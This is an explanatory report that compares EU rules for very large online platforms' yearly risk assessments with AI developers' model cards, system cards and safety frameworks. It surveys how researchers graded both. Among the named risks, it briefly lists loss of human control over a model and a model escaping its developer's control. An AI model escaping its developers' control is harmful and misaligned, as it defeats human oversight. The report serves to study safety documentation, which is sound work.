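# What published platform systemic risk assessments teach about AI lab safety documentation

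## What platforms and AI developers must write down, and for whom

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 European Union law, sets duties for online services, from small web hosts to the largest social networks, shops and search engines. The heaviest duties fall on services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated. Each of these services must study at least once a year what harm it may do to society, take measures against that harm, pay an outside auditor to check its compliance, and publish the results. Services that have done so include Facebook, TikTok, Amazon, Wikipedia and Booking.com.

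Companies that build advanced AI models write documents with a similar purpose. They describe each new model, its tests and its safeguards, and most of the large developers also keep a public policy on which dangerous abilities they look for and how they would respond. Until 2025, nearly all of this was voluntary. The EU and California now require parts of it, and New York will from January 2027. The platforms started earlier, and auditors, researchers and regulators have had several rounds of their reports to read. Those reports are some of the best evidence of what happens when the law requires technology companies to write about the dangers they create.

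### The yearly cycle of a platform

The cycle begins with designation, and the heavier duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company. From then on Article 34, in the text of the DSA published by the Council of the EU, requires the company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. Article 34 names four groups of risk:

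- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

For each of these risks, the company must consider the effect of its own choices about recommender systems (the algorithms that pick what a user sees next) and other algorithms, content moderation, terms of use and their enforcement, advertising systems, and data handling. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. So a video platform must assess whether its recommender helped spread harmful videos, not just count the ones it took down.

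Article 34 requires companies to weigh severity and probability but gives no scale for either. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) noted that the Commission had issued no formal guidance on method, and that each platform and auditor had largely chosen its own approach. LinkedIn's first published report was under 40 pages and Snapchat's was over 200, while Google covered its search engine, YouTube, app store, maps and shopping service in a single document.

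Besides reporting every year, a company must assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. In the best-known case, TikTok launched its rewards programme in France and Spain in 2024 without this assessment. The Commission opened proceedings over the omission, and TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU.

Article 35 requires safeguards, which the law calls mitigation measures, to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and to fit the specific risks the company found. It lists eleven examples, including changing the design of the service, testing and adapting algorithms, changing how advertisements appear, checking users' ages and labelling deepfakes. The examples are optional, so two companies with the same risk can choose quite different safeguards and both claim to comply.

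The company must then be audited under Article 37 at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor may not have sold the company related services in the preceding twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten years running, and may not take a fee that depends on the outcome. The audit covers the risk assessment, all the DSA's other due-diligence duties, and any codes of conduct the company has joined. The auditor must give an opinion on compliance, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion on some point must explain why, in what auditors call a disclaimer of opinion.

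If the auditor's opinion is not positive, it comes with recommendations and a timeframe. The company then has one month to reply to the auditor by adopting an audit implementation report. It may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe what it has done instead.

Article 42 requires the company to send the Commission and the national regulator in its EU home country the risk assessment, the list of safeguards, the audit and its reply to the audit as soon as each is complete. The company must publish all of them within three months of receiving the audit. If it consulted outsiders about its risks or safeguards, it must also publish information about those consultations.

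Before publishing, the company may remove confidential information or details that would weaken security or harm users, but regulators still get the full text and the reasons for each cut. The European Commission's guidance on the reports interprets this exception narrowly. A company cannot claim that a whole report is confidential, and it should black out what it removes so readers can see the gaps. In the first published reports, only TikTok and X visibly blacked out passages, according to *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024). Many observers had expected heavy redaction. Albert added that outsiders could not tell whether the other public versions matched what regulators had received.

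Even an unredacted report gives the public only the results. The company keeps the supporting documents for at least three years and hands them to regulators on request. Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can apply for internal data under a separate procedure. The board of national regulators must also publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks and of good practice in reducing them. The second overview (European Board for Digital Services, 2026) is dated 1 July 2026.

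### Why the public reads the reports late

The delay comes from tying publication to the audit, as the first-round dates in *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* (Jóźwiak, 2024) show. The Commission designated the first services on 25 April 2023. Their duties began four months later, so they wrote their first assessments in August 2023 and sent them to the regulators, who kept them confidential. The first audits were due a year later, in late August 2024, and services had three months to publish after receiving them. Between 22 November and 4 December 2024, 19 of the 25 services then designated published a risk assessment, and most of these assessments were about fifteen months old.

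The law thus ties publication to the audit, not the assessment. According to the Commission, this is so the public can compare the company's account with the auditor's. A newly designated service has no audit in its first year, so it has no duty to publish that year.

This caused some confusion in 2024. On the Commission's reading, companies had to publish their 2024 assessments but could keep their 2023 ones private, though it encouraged them not to. Most published only the 2023 assessment. Booking.com, Zalando and Pinterest published both, while Meta, AliExpress and Wikipedia published only the 2024 one. One likely reason for the confusion is that the auditors had just examined the year to August 2024, and the 2023 assessment was the current one for most of that year. The Commission says a company must publish its latest assessment even if no auditor has yet examined the period it covers.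 An audit and the assessment published with it may therefore cover different years. In this report, "the 2023 assessment" always means the one a company carried out in 2023, regardless of when it was published.

Later rounds have appeared at roughly the same time of year. When Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025) was published on 2 December 2025, the second batch of public reports was still some weeks away. By March 2026, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) had analysed three rounds of assessments, from 2023 to 2025, for *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026). The 2026 assessments are coming out now, but on 1 December Scott and Jahangir found that several documents were still missing (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026).

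The public waits less time for a finished assessment than it did in the first round. A company that finishes its assessment in August, at about the time its auditor reports, will publish it by the end of November. The figures in it are older, though. TikTok's 2026 assessment counts 75.7 million videos labelled as AI-generated, but the counting period ended on 31 March, eight months before Scott and Jahangir wrote about it.

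Services added to the list later follow their own calendar, and the long first-year delay applies to them too. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026. Their duties begin around December 2026 and their first audits are due a year later, so the public may not see their first risk assessments until about March 2028.

### Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks

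The documents that AI developers write come from research practice and company policy. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It was meant to be a short document accompanying a trained model, from which other people could learn what the model is for, which uses to avoid, and how well it performs for different groups, for example by age, sex or skin type. A reader could see from the card, for instance, that a face-recognition model with good average accuracy might do badly on darker-skinned women.

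This format was harder to apply to chat assistants and image generators, because their safety depends on the model and on the filters, instructions and rules of use around it. OpenAI adopted the name "system card" for its accounts of the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and of GPT-4 in 2023. Companies now use the two names loosely. Google tends to publish model cards, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, but both kinds of document cover capability tests, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, known limits and safeguards. Some run to well over a hundred pages.

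A safety framework, by contrast, is a standing policy that a company writes before it knows what its next model can do. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks at a summit in Seoul that same month.

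Most frameworks centre on a set of capability thresholds. For example, a company might decide that if a model could give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, it will not sell the model without stronger protection against misuse and theft. The company sets this rule in advance in its framework, then reports in the system card whether a particular model has reached the threshold. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms to reduce their risks, but not to state beforehand what level of risk would stop a launch.

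### What the law now requires of AI developers

In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act of 2024, which singles out general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The DSA uses the same phrase with a different meaning, as both the media-freedom centre CMPF and Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out. The DSA leaves systemic risk undefined and lists harms to society that the largest services must look for in their own design, functioning and use. The AI Act defines it as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on them.

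This difference determines what goes into the documents. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the AI Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues conclude, with some reluctance, that a harm counts as systemic under the AI Act only if the most advanced models make it markedly worse. Discrimination that an older model produces just as readily would then not count, however widespread it was. The DSA lists non-discrimination by name, so a platform has to assess risks to it whether the platform's technology is new or old. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA has the better concept, and on this point they seem right, since discrimination does people no less harm when the model is out of date.

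The AI Act leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can show compliance by signing and following the Code, or they can find another way to meet the same legal duties. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, while xAI signed only the *Safety & Security Chapter*. That chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the four named ones will probably get most of the attention.

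Signatories must write two main documents. The first is a safety framework. It must define measurable tiers of risk for each of the four named dangers, including at least one tier that the company's models have not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. At least once a year, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it.

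The second is a Model Report, due before a model goes on the EU market. The developer must argue that the remaining risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. It must supply all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when pushed to its full ability. It must also describe the limits of its safeguards, attach any available reports by outside evaluators, and explain why if it used no outside evaluators. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless little has changed or a successor is about to be released. On paper, these requirements are much more specific than those Article 34 sets for platforms.

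Developers send both documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must provide the full framework, and may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. The Code requires signatories to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard, though a developer may choose to publish the whole report. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

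California, by contrast, requires publication. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have fuller duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

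With each new model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required items. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why. A developer does not have to publish its assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models, but must send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

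The duties in New York's RAISE Act do not start until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to the Californian text. Like California's law, it will require large developers to publish a safety framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The act also creates a supervising office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

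The public can therefore read most of what a platform tells its regulator about systemic risk, though late and with some passages missing. An AI model's system card comes out much sooner, on or near the day of release. The fuller Model Report normally stays with the AI Office, and outsiders have no sure way to find out how much the two differ. The table compares the platform regime with the AI rules in force in December 2026.

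| | Platforms under the DSA | AI developers under the Code of Practice and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The company that runs the service | The company that develops the model |
| Trigger | Every year, and before any launch likely to have a critical impact on the risks | Release of a new or substantially changed model; yearly review of the framework |
| Reader | The Commission and a national regulator first, the public later | EU: mainly the AI Office. California: mainly the public, with a state office for risks from internal use |
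| Checker | An auditor whom the company pays, every year | EU: outside evaluators for some model tests, then the AI Office. California: no compulsory audit |
| What is published | Risk assessment, safeguards, audit and reply to the audit, minus confidential parts | EU: summaries, where necessary for safety. California: the framework and a report on each model, minus redactions |

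## How researchers judged the platforms' reports from 2023 to 2026

Researchers and campaign groups began reading the reports within days of the first publications in November 2024. They have now reviewed three rounds of assessments and mostly agree that the reports have become easier to navigate, but that outsiders still cannot learn from them how much harm a service causes or whether its safeguards work.

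### Who read what, and against which yardstick

On 6 December 2024, the academic Broughton Micova gave one of the first verdicts on the new reports in *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*. Using benchmarks from an earlier paper, Broughton Micova searched the reports for evidence on one risk, the spread of terrorist content. They held a few useful details, such as signs that services worked together against illegal content, but "overall they do not tell us much". One reason, in Broughton Micova's view, is that they are compliance documents. Companies write them to show that they are doing their best, and auditors check that policies and processes exist. Broughton Micova expected the reports to be most useful to researchers deciding which internal data to request.

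The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of non-profit organisations, academics and technologists, published its *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* in March 2025. The analysis covers Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The group looked for practices worth copying and examined how the companies had handled platform design, evidence and consultation, but it did not score the reports. Its main complaint was that nobody could verify the companies' claims about their safeguards. Most of the data in the reports was already public, so the group suspected that much of the text was recycled. For instance, the first half of Google Search's report describes Google's general social responsibility measures without making clear how they relate to the DSA.

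The Knight-Georgetown Institute reviewed the first reports and audits of all nineteen services that had published them, though only in a short brief. It welcomed large platforms' first public assessments of how they might contribute to harm. But it found no new information in the first round about the risks or how well the safeguards worked. One of its examples was Snapchat's report, which has seven pages on physical and mental well-being, mostly about harmful content. Snapchat did not consider how its own features might add to the problem, such as disappearing messages and Quick Add, which can recommend adults to minors.

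Two other organisations, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), studied a single item on the DSA's list, civic discourse and elections. In *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures*, Reich and Calabrese (2025) reviewed the first-round reports from the same six services as the Coordination Group. They found that companies had mostly reduced the subject to disinformation at election time. Facebook's report was highly structured, with 19 problem areas and 122 distinct risks. Instagram's was almost a copy of it, even though Instagram has younger users and depends much more on images and influencers.

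Liberties and EPD added LinkedIn for *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), their review of the reports published in late 2025, and drew four benchmarks from Articles 34 and 35:

- whether the company examines its own design, such as ranking by engagement or payments to creators, as a possible cause of harm;
- whether it treats civic discourse as more than an election-time problem;
- whether outsiders could evaluate its safeguards, for which they would need baseline figures, measured outcomes and reasons for choosing one measure over another;
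- whether readers can see who did the work and what difference consultation made.

The scale runs from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong).

| Company | Own design as a cause | Breadth of civic discourse | Safeguards open to evaluation | Governance and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Google (Search, YouTube) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| LinkedIn | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
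| TikTok | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No company scored above 3 on any measure, and none scored above 2 on whether outsiders could evaluate its safeguards. Liberties and EPD called the second set of reports a "consolidation" and saw little sign that the companies were learning from one round to the next.

ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (March 2026) covers a longer period than the other reviews. It examines reports from five platforms (Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube) over all three rounds, but only on fundamental rights. ECNL judged the reports against recommendations it had written in 2023 with Access Now, a digital-rights group. It doubted that outside organisations could learn anything meaningful about safeguards from the reports in their current form.

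### What improved and what did not

The clearest improvement is in how the reports treat fundamental rights. In the first round, most of the reports ECNL read had no section on these rights, only a few remarks scattered through other chapters. By the third round, every platform except YouTube had a dedicated section. Companies had also become more willing to admit that safeguards can themselves cause harm, as when automated moderation removes lawful posts. Liberties and EPD noticed some progress on design too. TikTok described its recommender system more clearly than other companies did and acknowledged that content can spread dangerously fast. LinkedIn considered whether its own design might make harm worse, but largely concluded that its professional character protects it.

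ECNL found much the same content as before under the new headings. No platform covered all the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and none seriously examined how its own data collection affects privacy. YouTube, for example, discussed whether third parties could obtain users' data, but not how its own advertising business profiles them. The companies still gave ratings without explaining them and cited figures that did not support their claims.

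Reports also tended to list possible harms without covering those that had occurred. In its 2025 assessment, Facebook listed several ways its moderation "can manifest" as a restriction on free expression. ECNL wanted to know which had occurred that year and how often.

Language was another persistent gap in the risk assessments. X's own figures from October 2025 show that it had no moderator for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. Platforms publish counts like these, but ECNL found little in the risk assessments about how moderator coverage affects people who use those languages. The platforms also didn't discuss how they handle widely spoken languages without official EU status, such as Catalan, Arabic and Turkish.

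The platforms also still gave little detail about their consultations. TikTok said it had attended RightsCon, a large digital-rights conference, but not what it had learned there. X named a few non-profit organisations, but most of the outside bodies it dealt with were governments and law enforcement agencies.

One possible explanation for this pattern is that adding a section heading carries little risk for a company, whereas a regulator could use a figure for how many children saw harmful videos as evidence against the company. The reviewers did not test this explanation, but it fits what they found.

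### Reports that reviewers praised

X received some of the warmest praise, although reviewers also had many criticisms of it. Reich and Calabrese liked the structure of its 2023 assessment, which follows the DSA's own list and puts the risks to elections and the safeguards against them in one place. They also credited X with citing research for its decisions, though they doubted the quality of some of that research. In *From First to Second Iteration*, Liberties and EPD also found X's report well structured, and said X was more open than its peers about chilling effects, where people stop speaking for fear of the consequences.

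Citing evidence made X easier to criticise. Its 2023 assessment mentions a 2021 study by Twitter's own researchers and university colleagues, which found that the platform's algorithm amplified political content. Across seven countries, mainstream right-wing parties gained at least as much from this amplification as left-wing parties, and often substantially more. X presented the study as proof of how hard it is to establish cause and effect. Because X had named its source, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group could look it up and ask what else supported that reading.

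The group also praised YouTube for stating that its features might encourage addictive behaviour in children. YouTube listed specific safeguards, such as break reminders and switching off autoplay for supervised accounts, but neither its report nor its audit explained how anyone had tested them. The group praised TikTok for using the same table layout for every risk, and Meta for a rating scheme that takes account of how many people a risk reaches, although Meta did not publish the numbers. These reviewers praised clear layout or candour about a risk, but none of them singled out a report for showing that a safeguard had worked.

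### What the Commission's guidelines changed in 2026

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors online. In their first look at the 2026 assessments for Tech Policy Press, Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child-protection processes with those guidelines, which they had not done a year earlier. Snapchat added the risks of children under 13 getting onto the service and of criminals recruiting minors, both of which relate directly to what the Commission now expects.

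Official guidance can therefore change what companies write about, and fairly quickly. It also makes it easier to see when a company refuses to follow it. Pornhub again declined to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe alternatives and put adults' privacy at risk. Readers can judge this argument against the Commission's position, as Pornhub's auditor did when it rejected the reasoning.

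It is much less certain that the guidelines have made the reports more informative. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" them, but readers can't learn from that phrase what changed on Facebook or how many children the change affected. The evidence is also preliminary. Scott and Jahangir used a search tool that matches exact words, so it is better for finding mentions of a subject than for judging what a company wrote about it, and it can miss passages that use different terms.

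Earlier guidance had less effect. In 2024 the Commission issued detailed guidelines on protecting elections. Most of the assessments published that November predate the guidelines, but Meta's came later. Reich and Calabrese complained that no company, including Meta, had made it easy to check whether it followed them. The low scores on civic discourse in the table above come from the next set of reports.

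One likely reason for the difference is enforcement. According to the European Board for Digital Services, the Commission uses the minors guidelines as a benchmark when it supervises platforms' separate duty under Article 28 to keep children safe. Child protection is also the Board's first priority. The revised election guidelines will be another test. The Board (2026) expected the Commission to adopt them before the end of the year, so the 2027 assessments should be the first that can fully respond to them.

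Guidelines do not explain all the changes in the 2026 reports. Companies also wrote far more about generative AI, which most of them had rated as only an emerging threat the year before. Google added the risks that people turn to AI when thinking about suicide and that they form unhealthy attachments to chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. It mostly discussed images made elsewhere, though it was under investigation at the time over images generated by its own chatbot, Grok.

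### Reports that are hard to find, search and compare

Each of the reports ECNL reviewed runs to more than 100 pages, and specific information can be hard to find. According to the Coordination Group, a reader who wanted to know which time-management tools Instagram counted as a safeguard had to turn to another section of the report, follow a link to a general safety page, find the part called "support tools" and then open another page. That page was written for ordinary users and had no information on whether the tools worked.

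Companies also divide up the risks differently. Amazon used four broad categories. TikTok split illegal content into child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and hate speech, and narrowed public health to medical misinformation. Google worked from 40 risk statements. Meta added its own category for deceptive and misleading content. Each scheme may suit its company, but a researcher comparing platforms on public health, for example, must first work out where each one covers it. The companies' rating scales also differ.

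Nearly all the reports are PDF files. The DSA requires machine-readable formats for some other documents, such as the regular transparency reports on content moderation, but not for risk assessments. Software that extracts text from PDFs often garbles tables, which is where companies tend to put their ratings.

Readers also depend on the companies to keep the reports online and unchanged, because the Commission's website only links to the companies' own pages. Open Terms Archive (2025), a project that records changes to the terms of online services, pointed out that nobody could verify whether a company had altered a report after publishing it. In October 2025, it and the organisation CheckFirst began to store copies of the reports and log every change. Open Terms Archive gave no example of an altered report in its announcement, but edits made before the tracking began may never be discovered.

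Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive* was built for this purpose but still has gaps. It lists Zalando's three reports as missing because automatic downloads fail. Wikipedia published its 2024 report as a ZIP archive, which the project's software cannot track, and Booking.com's report for the same year could not be converted into reliable text. Pornography sites host their own reports, and many workplace filters block those sites.

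A report can also go out of date when the platform changes. X's 2023 assessment listed blocking other users among its protections against gender-based violence. In 2024, the year that assessment became public, X changed the feature so that blocked accounts could still read a user's public posts.

### The regulators' summary and its critics

The European Board for Digital Services, the national regulators' board, published the first of its yearly overviews on 18 November 2025. The Board stated that it was not assessing whether any company complied with the law, and it declined to call any safeguard a good or best practice. Even so, Poland's regulator, UKE, described the overview in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025) as presenting "a set of effective measures". Agence Europe reported in the headline of *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*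 that the Commission considered the platforms' management of risk "generally effective".

Scott concluded from the first overview that regulators still depended on the companies to point out problems. Scott also saw the overview as partly political, since the Board repeatedly defended the DSA against accusations of censorship from the US government and others. Liberties and EPD worried that because the Board set no standards, companies might think small procedural improvements were enough.

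The fullest critique comes from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) objected that readers cannot trace the Board's claims to their sources. For example, the Board extended the risk area of elections and public security to cover the treatment of public figures because "several" companies and non-profit organisations had reported such risks. It did not name them, so readers cannot tell whether the problem is general to social networks or limited to two or three services. Watolla also found no analysis of how often each risk occurs or how it varies between countries, although the DSA requires the Board to report the most "prominent and recurrent" risks in the Union and in its member states.

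Watolla seems to have misread the Board on one point. Watolla describes the overview as covering only risks that have already materialised, but the Board wrote that it would not present risks "that would have materialised". In the second overview, the Board repeats this sentence after remarking that a risk of harm differs from harm that has occurred. The Board was leaving out actual harm, which is arguably the worse omission. ECNL criticised the platforms for the same omission.

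The second overview, of July 2026, addresses some of these objections. It covers 25 services, quotes named companies with page numbers, and groups many safeguards by type of service, which separates online shops from social networks. The Board also included risks that companies had not reported if several independent experts had corroborated them. But much of the main text still attributes its findings to "providers" or "some CSOs" (civil society organisations), and the Board again named no best practices. Its account of the companies' assessments draws on the published versions, even though regulators hold the full ones, so the public learns little from it about what the companies left out.

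### How far to trust the reviewers

Most of these reviewers campaign for stricter regulation of platforms or for users' rights, and some have a direct interest in the outcome. The Coordination Group and its two partner coalitions represent nearly 200 organisations and researchers, and the group complained that companies had consulted none of them. ECNL judged the reports against its own advice. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but such reviewers are likely to notice failures first.

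The reviews are also not fully independent of one another. ECNL's reading of the first round contributed to the Coordination Group's analysis, and the group's comments on X's use of evidence repeat Reich and Calabrese almost word for word. It is safer to count three separate readings of the first round: Broughton Micova's, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's and the non-profit organisations' combined. All three reached much the same verdict, which is still some evidence that it is right, especially as Broughton Micova is an academic who is not campaigning on the issue.

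Researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which appear in nearly every review, and paid much less attention to marketplaces, app stores and pornography sites. The scores in *From First to Second Iteration* deserve some caution because Liberties and EPD listed the questions they asked but did not explain how they turned the answers into a 2 or a 3. ECNL made a similar criticism of X's risk tiers. Liberties and EPD also did not score the first round, so their scores cannot show a trend.

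The reviewers read the public versions of the reports, which Reich and Calabrese understood to be "very close" to what the Commission had received. If so, most of the data missing from the public versions was also missing from the originals, although outsiders cannot confirm this and the companies' supporting files may contain more. The reviews are therefore good evidence that the public cannot check the companies' claims, but weaker evidence of how much analysis the companies did in private.

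The companies' own defence is known mainly through their critics. According to the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, one reason platforms have given for publishing so little data is that it would reveal trade secrets or help people who want to abuse the service. The group responded by listing many figures it thinks companies could safely release, such as how many users are exposed to harmful content each month and how many of those exposures come from the platform's own recommendations. It proposed publishing only a rough range for the most sensitive item, the weight of each signal in a ranking algorithm. TikTok and YouTube already publish exposure figures for misinformation under a separate code of conduct, so secrecy cannot justify withholding all such figures.

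The companies' second reason is that the DSA does not explicitly require them to include supporting data in the report. This is a stronger argument than their first, since the duty to publish covers only the results. The group responds by relying on a recital about users' trust, but a recital is an introductory passage that creates no duty of its own. The Commission could largely settle the argument by specifying which figures it expects, and ECNL, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Liberties and EPD have all asked it for clearer guidance.

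## How researchers have graded AI developers' safety documents

Researchers have graded AI developers' documents more often than platforms' risk assessments, and usually with numbers. In the most recent index, no company earned better than a C+, and in the most detailed rating of safety frameworks, the median company scored 18%. The graders' main complaint, which reviewers of platforms' assessments also made, is that companies name their safeguards but seldom publish evidence that they work.

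### What the graders looked for

The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to the treatment of whistleblowers. The Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the Institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got above a D+ for "existential safety", meaning its plans for keeping control of AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival.

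Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had a narrower focus in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which measures how much a company discloses about its main model and how people use it. They gave 13 companies a yes or no on each of 100 items. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The final average was just under 41. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14.

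Companies disclosed least about their training data. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with that data, so readers can't tell how much of a good result comes from memorization. Disclosure about risk was not much better. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published any evaluation of whether their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities because those results help sell a model, while risk results could be used to sue them.

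The most detailed rating of safety frameworks comes from the research organisation SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary) and marked down phrases like "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

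On some items, every company scored close to zero. None committed to a process for finding kinds of risk not yet listed, and none published estimates of how likely or severe its modelled risks were. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since their criteria describe practices that older industries took decades to develop. But the 51% figure is harder to excuse, because it comes entirely from commitments that other AI companies already make.

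Five companies appear in all three exercises.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall grade, July 2026 | Wan and colleagues, score out of 100, 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, framework score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 46 | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | 35 | 33% |
| Google | C | 41 | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | about 30 | 21% |
| xAI | F | 14 | 16% |

(Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as 43 in one passage, but 46 fits their comparison with OpenAI.)

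Anthropic ranks first and xAI last in every column, which is some evidence that the grades reflect real differences. The middle rankings depend more on the method. Meta scores slightly higher than Google on frameworks because Stelling and colleagues counted only written commitments, and Google's framework relied more on discretionary wording. Google does better where graders also count research, model cards and other disclosures.

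The scores also go out of date quickly. Wan and colleagues graded the models that were current in May 2025. Stelling and colleagues graded a version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### Whether the scores are rising or falling

The average score in the Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The test changed in 2025, so the drop may not mean that companies became much more secretive. Of the 100 items, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made some items stricter. The number of companies that prepared their own reports also fell, from 14 in 2024, when they often published information for the first time, to seven in 2025.

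Some of the decline is still real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025, even though it came third overall.

The AI Safety Index is easier to compare over time because 35 of its 37 indicators carried over from the previous edition. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received lower grades (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek), three received the same grade and only Meta received a higher one. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain some of these changes. The Future of Life Institute also found that companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they neared a danger threshold.

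*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured this kind of change directly and is the closest study so far of documents that now have legal force under California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, what a commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then checked whether a reader of only the company's own account of the revision, such as its changelog or announcement, would learn about the change.

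Companies' accounts of their revisions usually did not tell readers what had changed. Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight revisions that came with an account. The accounts omitted 30% of these changes and gave only the general subject of another 34%, for which a reader would have to compare the two versions to find out what had changed. The remaining revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

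Companies were also less likely to disclose changes that weakened a commitment, failing to identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In the next version, it removed the number and referred only to "historical rates", but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI dropped a commitment to continue enabling external research and government access to its models, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. It did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its changelog.

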